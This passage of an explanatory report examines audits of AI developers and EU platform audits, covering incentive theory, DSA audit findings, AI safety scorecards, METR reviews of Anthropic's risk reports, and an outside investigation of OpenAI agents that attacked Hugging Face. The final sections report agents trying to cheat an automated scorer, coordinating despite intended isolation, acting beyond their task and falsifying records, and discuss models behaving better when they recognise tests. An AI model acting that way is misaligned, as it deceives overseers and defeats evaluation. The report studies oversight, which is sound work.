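| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the two kinds of work compete, raising the reward from 0.5 to 2 eliminates the unobserved work. The developer's total effort doubles from 1 to 2, so the cause isn't laziness or dishonesty. A reviewer who returned every year would see steady improvement. When *g* is negative, the same increase in the reward produces more of both kinds of work, so the harm depends on whether they compete.

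Whether a higher reward reduces safety also depends on how much good the unobserved work does. With *g* at 0.5, it reduces safety only if a unit of unobserved effort does more than twice as much good as a unit of observed effort. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the total benefit falls from 3 to 2 if unobserved effort does three times as much good, but rises from 1 to 2 if both are equally useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives the same cut-off, beyond which the best reward for the observed work is negative.

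Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which a worker can move attention freely between tasks and the job is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. Any reward for the measured task then leads the worker to abandon the other, so the client does best to pay a fixed price. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A homeowner can measure the delay but not the builder's attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often tie payment to deadlines. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design during construction and so make the original deadline meaningless.

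Some of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other evidence comes from electronics companies. Where individual sales were hard to measure, these companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents. This fits the theory, but selling electronic components is very different from testing AI models. The illustration also treats the developer as a single person with fixed motives. A real company could hire a separate compliance team, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people can prevent this kind of neglect. That would help less if the compliance team kept asking the engineers to explain their tests.

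Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers consider paying bonuses for compliance and penalising non-compliance, to discourage employees from hiding problems. The theory gives a reason to be careful with this. In the illustration, a bonus for complete paperwork would raise *r*. If the people who receive it also design the tests, the developer might get excellent records but worse tests.

### How the measure and the organisation change

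The illustration assumes that the reviewer sees the observed work accurately. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to keep drawing the same conclusions from it. Goodhart's law, as usually summarised, warns that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before anyone graded safety reports, a long and detailed one was probably a fair sign of careful work, because a careless developer had little reason to write it. Once detailed reports earn approval, careless developers will write them too. The reviewer then loses a clue to how much unobserved work developers are doing, in addition to developers doing less of it.

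The social psychologist Donald T. Campbell formulated a related principle in 1979. As the online reference entry *Campbell's Law* explains, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating, so that their scores no longer measured what they knew.

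The activity being checked can also get worse. Some American police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved, and burglars there could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some they hadn't committed. Similarly, an AI developer that may release a model only if it scores below a threshold could try less hard to draw out the model's full ability. The developer in the illustration, by contrast, does the work it gets credit for.

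Michael Power, an accounting scholar, describes a slower change in *The Audit Society* (1999). He argues that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with harmful side effects. Organisations document and standardise their work so that auditors can follow it. For example, a developer might replace open-ended arguments among engineers about a suspicious result with a form with a box for concerns, because the form leaves a record. New employees might then learn that safety work means filling in the form.

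Power's account therefore suggests that a developer's own motive for unobserved work, which the illustration holds fixed, can weaken. If that motive, *k*, falls from 1 to 0.5 while the reward, *r*, stays at 1 and *g* stays at 0.5, unobserved effort drops from 0.67 to zero and observed effort rises from 0.67 to 1.

Research on workplace safety supports part of this account. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), a study of audits of health and safety management systems, describes organisations producing paperwork for the sake of the audit and pursuing audit scores instead of safety. It concludes that these audits have become a ritual and that preparing for them distracts organisations from making work safer. But it also attributes the problems partly to confused criteria and to auditors who lack skill or independence, so better auditing might solve some of them. The EU's audits of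 online platforms, which began before anyone had settled the criteria, are a closer comparison for AI.

Maltby (2007) rejects Power's broader diagnosis in the title of *There is no such thing as an audit society*. Power himself wrote in The Independent in the 1990s that businesses and public bodies have strong tendencies towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight, and that demanding audits are often necessary. He objected that Britain had taken a narrow idea of auditing too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability.

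### When checking visible work helps

The case for starting with visible work is strongest for a developer that does not care about safety. If *k* is zero in the illustration and *g* is still 0.5, the developer does no unobserved work, whatever the reward. Rewarding observed work therefore cannot reduce the unobserved work, and may at least get the promised tests run. A paperwork check could do the most damage at conscientious developers, which least need checking, because they have more unobserved work to lose.

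Simple checks can help a reviewer find out which developers are conscientious. If a developer promised to test a model for its ability to help build biological weapons and can't produce any results, the reviewer has learned something important without having to judge the quality of a test. The state auditors' test calls to New York City's complaint hotline were equally simple and revealing.

Visible work can also support work that is harder to observe. An engineer who has to write down why a test is adequate may discover that nobody knows. Complete logs make it easier to investigate a strange result months later. In industries that handle dangerous chemicals, audits can reveal that a temporary way of operating has become permanent. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell reviewers about problems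 they have not reported to senior management. Employees are more likely to disclose such problems in an interview, though, so a reviewer who only reads documents would miss some of this benefit.

The same check can help at first and do harm later. A first review might make engineers keep test logs that they should already have been keeping. By the fifth, they might be spending a week converting good logs into a new template. In the illustration *g* is fixed, but in practice it could start negative and become positive as the paperwork grows. A finding that documentation improved safety in the first year would therefore be weak evidence for requiring twice as much documentation.

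### How to tell support from competition

To tell whether a check is helping, someone has to examine the unobserved work directly, at least occasionally. Better paperwork is not enough evidence, because in the illustration observed effort rises with the reward whether or not the check helps.

One way to tell whether reviews are shifting a developer's effort towards whatever is inspected is to check something the developer did not expect. Suppose a reviewer has examined the records of a developer's biological weapons tests for two years. It could ask specialists to rerun some of the cyberattack tests without warning and compare the results with a similar exercise from before the reviews began. If the tests in both areas have become more reliable, the reviews are probably supporting good work generally. If the biological records have improved but the cyberattack tests have become worse, the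 developer is probably moving effort towards what the reviewer inspects. Schools could similarly give students an unfamiliar test of the same skills.

A reviewer could also ask where the time for documentation came from. If the engineers who design tests now spend ten hours a week on records and ten fewer on investigating odd results, documentation is taking time away from investigation. It probably isn't if a new hire keeps the records and the engineers investigate as much as before. But timesheets are only a rough guide, and staff may fill them in differently once they know a reviewer will read them.

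The developer's response to findings also helps show whether reviews affect its safety work. They do if they lead it to replace weak tests, fix safeguards or delay a release, but they may be improving only the documents if it resolves every finding by adding a signature or rewriting a procedure. Even then, the early rounds would be worthwhile if they found a few cases of gross neglect, especially if the developer then ran tests it had previously skipped.

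Following the same developers before and after a new check begins would be more reliable than comparing developers with one another, because a conscientious company may both keep good records and do careful unobserved work, even if the records contribute nothing to the work. Introducing the check at different times for different companies would help separate its effect from general improvements in testing. Counting catastrophes would reveal very little, because they are rare and there are few developers to compare. Errors that specialists find when they rerun tests should be more common, so researchers could compare them much sooner.

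## What happened when the EU required platform audits before standards existed?

The closest large-scale test of these worries is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the biggest social networks, online shops and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Many of the audited duties are very broad, and the first auditors had little official guidance on what counted as compliance.

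The strictest rules apply to services that roughly a tenth or more of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission decides which services meet that threshold and enforces the rules against them.

### How platforms differ from AI developers

Platforms' duties are set by law, while AI developers have often written their own commitments. The law also gives platform auditors a right to the relevant data, whereas most AI evaluators have to negotiate access. Anyone can open an account on a social network and see what it recommends, but the riskiest AI model may be one that only the developer's staff can use. Scam advertisements, unlike AI catastrophes, are also common enough for an auditor to count.

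These differences mostly make platforms easier to audit. If platform auditors relied on paperwork anyway, reviewers of AI developers could easily do the same. However, accounting firms carried out nearly all the platform audits, and specialist AI evaluators might be more willing to run technical tests.

The two fields have also begun to overlap. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The duties cover risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and threats to elections and public security, which only partly match the risks in OpenAI's own safety framework.

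### What the law asks auditors to judge

Under Article 37 of the DSA, a platform must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance with each duty. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and an auditor who is not fully satisfied must recommend specific measures. The platform publishes the audit report and a second report on how it responded to the recommendations.

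Some duties are simple, such as having a contact point for public authorities. Articles 34 and 35 are more open-ended. Article 34 requires platforms to identify and assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic discourse. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take measures to reduce the risks, and auditors must consider whether these measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. When the first audits began, there were no settled benchmarks for the risk assessments or the measures.

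An auditor can't fully separate compliance from adequacy here, because a platform whose measures don't work has arguably broken the law.

Under the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436, auditors should define their criteria based on information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that this only lets auditors use the platform's metrics. On his reading, they must still decide for themselves what the law means, or the audit will test compliance with the platform's interpretation instead of the DSA. He admits that the wording is somewhat ambiguous, and most of the first auditors seem to have willingly left the interpretation to the platforms.

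### Where the first auditors found their criteria

Nineteen services published audits in the first cycle. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The first audits followed ISAE 3000, the standard that requires suitable criteria, so the auditors needed a source of criteria.

In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the DSA into the space for the criterion and added Meta's own definition of a term where Meta had one. Its contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY stated that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

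One of these definitions covered user complaints, which platforms must handle in a "timely" manner and "without undue delay". Facebook defined both as within 72 hours. An auditor can easily check whether Facebook met that deadline, but the result does not show whether 72 hours is fast enough. Facebook had not defined "without undue delay" for notices from trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority.

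Other platforms defined the same words differently. The DSA says that users must have a "directly and easily accessible" way to change how a service recommends content to them. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared the definitions:

| Platform | Meaning of "directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Entry points that are intuitive, reliable and easy to find |
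| Snapchat | Tools available to all users |
| Pinterest | A pop-up at first, and one click to reach the option |
| TikTok | Redacted from the public report |

A setting five menus deep could meet Snapchat's definition but fail Pinterest's, so positive opinions on this duty don't show that two platforms are equally easy to use.

Even the critics see a benefit in the publication of these definitions. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's published threshold is seven violations in a year, after which it imposes a 24-hour block limited to a geographical area. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, a criticism he could not have made while the number was private. Regulators can also now compare platforms' definitions.

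An auditor who never interprets the law can miss a problem that doesn't involve a defined term. Very large platforms must offer an option for recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that the option on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY had no criterion requiring that users be able to make an effective choice, and it did not mention this as a problem.

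### Checking the process of a risk assessment

Albert read all 19 reports and concluded that most auditors had dealt with the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35 by checking procedures. They looked at whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a countermeasure and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law.

At YouTube, for instance, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds the company used to rate the probability and severity of each risk. EY's report doesn't make clear whether EY questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

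The recommendations were also mostly procedural. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

EY, KPMG and Deloitte added a disclaimer about algorithms to their audit reports. In the YouTube report, EY gave no form of assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", saying that algorithms may not work consistently and may reflect their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since those flaws are a reason to examine an algorithm more closely. That may be slightly unfair, because EY inspected some of YouTube's code and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description. But many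 of the harms that worried legislators come from what the algorithms recommend, and a correct description of the factors reveals very little about the resulting recommendations.

### Four audits of the same three rules

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how auditors handle algorithms. They compared how auditors had checked compliance with three sets of rules in the first-cycle reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report in full. For each platform and rule, the team recorded the checks the auditor described, the evidence, any limits the auditor admitted and the conclusion.

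| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the option worked throughout the period |
| No profiling-based advertising to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Said it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
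| No advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

EY used a stronger check of recommendations at YouTube than at Meta, so the differences don't come only from firms using different methods. All three checks of sensitive advertising could also miss the same violation. A platform could learn which users watch videos about chemotherapy and show them advertisements for cancer treatments without any advertiser selecting a health category or typing a banned word.

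Solarova and colleagues suggest that the audit opinions may reflect the auditors' choice of method more than real differences in compliance. They also noticed that TikTok did worse where its auditor admitted lacking evidence, while YouTube got a positive conclusion based on claims without supporting statistics. This is worrying because platforms would be penalized for their auditors' honesty. But these findings rest on four reports by two firms, and the researchers saw only the public versions. The confidential annexes may describe better tests.

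They recommend adding audits that use simulated users. In their example, accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and as 18- to 25-year-olds would follow the same interests for 20 days, and the auditor would count the personalised advertisements each group saw. This would test what the system does rather than how the company describes it. However, they would conclude that the platform was profiling minors unless the minors saw significantly fewer personalised advertisements. With only a few accounts in each group, random variation could hide a real difference and lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the platform was profiling minors.

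### No opinion where the Commission was investigating

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, and KPMG skipped six at TikTok. Both auditors said they did so because the Commission was already investigating. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers of opinion on their systemic risk duties for the same reason.

The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. According to Albert, the group's position paper advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many of these cases because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks the unstated reason is fear of liability if the Commission later disagrees.

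The auditors have a reasonable case. A firm that approves a platform's risk assessment a month before the Commission condemns it will look careless, even if it judged its own evidence correctly. Guidance also came late. The EU's council of digital regulators published its first report on systemic risks and ways to reduce them in November 2025 (UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*), about a year after the first audits came out.

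Still, the argument for staying silent about the duties under investigation seems weak, and those were the duties regulators had most reason to worry about. Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no explicit exemption for them. EY also wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so Meta had not denied it anything. Auditors can never be sure that nobody else holds contrary evidence, and EY could have reported what its own evidence showed while noting that the Commission was still investigating. The delegated regulation requires auditors to run tests when they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and Holznagel argues that an official investigation should itself raise such doubts.

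### X gets a critical audit and changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first cycle, instead gave opinions on the disputed duties, even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. FTI was the only auditor in that cycle to give a negative opinion on systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but could not produce it. FTI also criticised X for counting its policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their reach only as a safeguard, without considering the harm those posts could do.

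FTI was also more willing to choose its own criteria. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, which is about as vague as many AI commitments. FTI applied specific readability tests and explained what it had measured, so a critic could dispute its choice of test.

FTI's audit also had weaknesses. Most of its criticisms of X's risk management were about missing procedures, and Chapman reports that FTI lacked the resources to carry out its planned tests of X's recommendations. X may also have complied less than other platforms, so the audit doesn't show how many of the others FTI would have failed.

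X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the duties were still unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second audit cycle, X hired BDO, which followed the industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

Albert asks whether a platform can now replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's motives aren't known, and changing auditors can be healthy. Some other EU rules require it, to protect auditors' independence. But only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 original services, and X could expect BDO to decline to give opinions where FTI had given them.

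### What the second cycle's figures measure

Twenty-three services published audits in late 2025. The most detailed figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is one of the main auditors, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement.

| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
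| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Whole audits: negative overall | 84% | 83% |

In the second audit cycle, 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative, but 83% of audits had a negative overall opinion. A single negative opinion on an obligation seems to make the overall opinion negative, because the only two platforms with a favourable overall opinion, Stripchat and Snapchat, had no negative opinions on any obligation.

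BDO gave X no negative opinion on any single obligation, but gave it a negative opinion overall because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation, and EY gave them no overall opinion. A reader who compared X's two audits obligation by obligation might also conclude that X had fixed the faults FTI found in the first, when BDO had given no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

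KPMG describes steady improvement between the two audit cycles, but four platforms were new in the second, so the cycles cover different groups. KPMG also seems to have left out disclaimers, the cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, because its percentages for individual obligations add up to 100% without them.

Its separate breakdown of the systemic risk duties does include them:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
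|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

By contrast, 87% of opinions were fully positive on Article 34(3), which requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. This is consistent with auditors being most confident about records. KPMG attributes the many comments on the other duties to how broad and subjective the articles are, and asks for more guidance. In those comments, auditors often called for better documentation.

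The audits found real failures, though often in work that is easy to observe. Auditors gave the most negative opinions on the obligation to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. They gave 43% of platforms a negative opinion on it, up from 15% a year earlier. Those failures affect users, and lenient auditing seems unlikely to fully explain KPMG's figures. Negative opinions on recommendation systems, meanwhile, fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% of the total depending on the rule.

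Better audit opinions don't necessarily mean better risk assessments, because a platform could have improved its records and notices without assessing election risks more carefully. *From First to Second Iteration*, a comparison by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in how platforms understood and addressed risks to elections and civic discourse.

### The third cycle and the Commission's response

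Some third-cycle reports were still unpublished on 1 December 2026, so it is too early for comparable figures. The clearest change so far concerns children. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025.

These guidelines give auditors a criterion that the platform did not write. For example, asking users their age is not enough to meet them, though EY had accepted roughly that from Meta under a related rule in the first cycle. The guidelines are not binding. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, KPMG staff Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expected platforms to follow them or explain why not, but were unsure how far auditors would apply them.

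Pornhub chose to explain why it refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had done the same the year before, so the guidelines may not have been the reason for the rating.

Albert noted in late 2025 that the Commission had not yet addressed whether auditors may stay silent during an investigation, and it does not appear to have ruled on this since. It has concentrated on its own cases against platforms, where it has been much more willing than most auditors to judge substance.

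In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the blue badges on "verified" accounts misled users. It calculated that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). An auditor who only checked whether a person reviewed each application would have found a working procedure. X argued that the DSA needed more guidelines before anyone could enforce it, but the Commission answered that the law was enforceable as it stood (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*).

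A court has since supported the Commission on a related point. Stripchat reported about 31 million monthly users after subtracting the 49% of visitors who left quickly. The Commission rejected that adjustment and counted about 62 million, which put the site above the 45 million threshold. The EU had never prescribed a counting method, but according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the General Court let the Commission reject the platform's figures as long as it gave sufficient reasons. The case was not about audits, but it suggests that no one has to accept a company's method just because there is no official one. However, an auditor whom the company can replace is in a weaker position to object than the Commission.

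The Commission has also begun to reach conclusions on duties that auditors gave no opinion on. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that Meta had acknowledged the risk in four annual assessments that barely changed, and that the Commission believes Meta underestimated how likely such advertisements were. Meta rejects the findings and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements since last year. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and EY's first audit then gave no opinion on Meta's systemic risk duties, so users waited more than two and a half years for even a preliminary public judgement.

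The day after that announcement, the Commission asked for evidence for an evaluation of the whole DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) include complaint handling and codes of conduct but not audits, though anyone can comment until 22 January.

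## What have outside checks of AI developers found so far?

Unlike auditors of online platforms, most people who check AI developers have to rely on what the companies publish. A few have been invited to see private evidence, and they have reached very different kinds of findings from the rest.

### Scorecards built on public information

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

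The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

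The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

A zero could mean that a company left its weights unprotected, or that it protected them without describing how. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep most of them without publishing anything. It also has a good reason to keep its defences secret, because the details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points, but argue that each of the three indicators was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

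A third possibility is that the commitment hardly applied to some signatories, which largely don't develop models and have few weights to protect. On watermarking, by contrast, companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically, which helped raise the average to 92%. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%.

High scores can mislead too. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a US government consortium, but it wasn't clear that anyone shared information about risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers believed that encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to give credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted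 them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June. The grades below come from the institute's two-page summary.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
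| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | F |

A company can get a low grade here without having hidden its work or broken a promise. The experts judged companies against absolute standards, so a developer could keep every commitment and still get a D because the commitments were weak. For example, Anthropic had backed away from its promise to pause development, and the Institute told it to reverse that change. The survey lets companies describe unpublished work, but it is still their own account. The Institute also publishes only the average of the experts' grades, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed.

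The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked whether the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments had kept their promises by the February 2025 deadline. Most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one component, according to a press release reprinted by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

A company's silence is much stronger evidence of a breach in this case, because the signatories had promised to publish a safety framework. A company that published nothing broke that promise, even if its engineers were careful in private. Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks since those verdicts, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling Mistral to publish a full one.

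### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk at least three times, each time using private evidence. The first review covered sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by an AI system that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR. METR agreed with the conclusion.

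Anthropic made the same argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and the five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the redactions broadly reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

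METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections to the reasoning. One concerned Anthropic's search for dangerous goals, which relied partly on artificial scenarios. METR expected the model to recognise some of these as tests, and a model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals.

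The other objection concerned the evidence for what the model could not do, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Three first said it was likely that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, then counted their answers as negative and reported that none of the 16 believed it could be done in that time. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

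METR encountered the same survey again when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and this time the reviewers saw the questions. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also reports that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted that employee as a no.

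A reviewer without AI expertise could have found both problems, given the questionnaire and the answers. METR's other major criticism required that expertise. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without full automation, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

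In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. This form of verdict is unusually useful because it separates whether the conclusion is true from whether the developer has shown it, though a company could still quote only the favourable half.

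### What the reviews changed

Anthropic revised its sabotage report after METR commented on a draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also prepared a version of its May review without a complaint about a miscounted employee, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

These changes affected the reports, not the model or its safeguards. They still have some value, because the reports are supposed to give readers an accurate picture of the risk. A better sign of METR's influence on safety would be whether Anthropic followed METR's advice to monitor close to 100% of the activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10%.

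Anthropic also told METR privately about methodological problems in its tests of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It redacted nothing from the May review, and METR rephrased one minor point in the March one. Still, readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable review. METR said that in future it wanted the company to be able to redact parts of a review but not block it, and the employee-level access that Anthropic announced in October comes without a veto.

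Not every risk report gets an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

METR's reviews also do not establish whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, have both promised outside compliance reviews, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a result.

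### How outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis was 91 pages long and that OpenAI's report, published the same day, was 37.

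The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or tried to conceal their actions. The investigators didn't need a safety standard to answer the questions, because none was about whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

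Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by permitted means, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's early account as agents breaking in to steal solutions.

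The investigators could call this misbehaviour without a general theory of how AI should behave, because the instructions told the agents to use only one specified weakness in the target program. The agents' recorded reasoning also showed they recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to help fool the scorer rather than people, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

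### How complete the evidence was

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators initially worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They returned twice, and on the last visit received 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, which OpenAI had selected by whether the agent had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues significantly revised their report as a result. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a weaker report, possibly without knowing it.

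To test whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched their collection for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Financial auditors use similar checks, and this one worked even though OpenAI supplied all the data.

The analysis was harder to verify. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view too readily. They found no case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Their findings about individual motives therefore deserve less confidence than the number of messages.

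### What the inquiry could not judge

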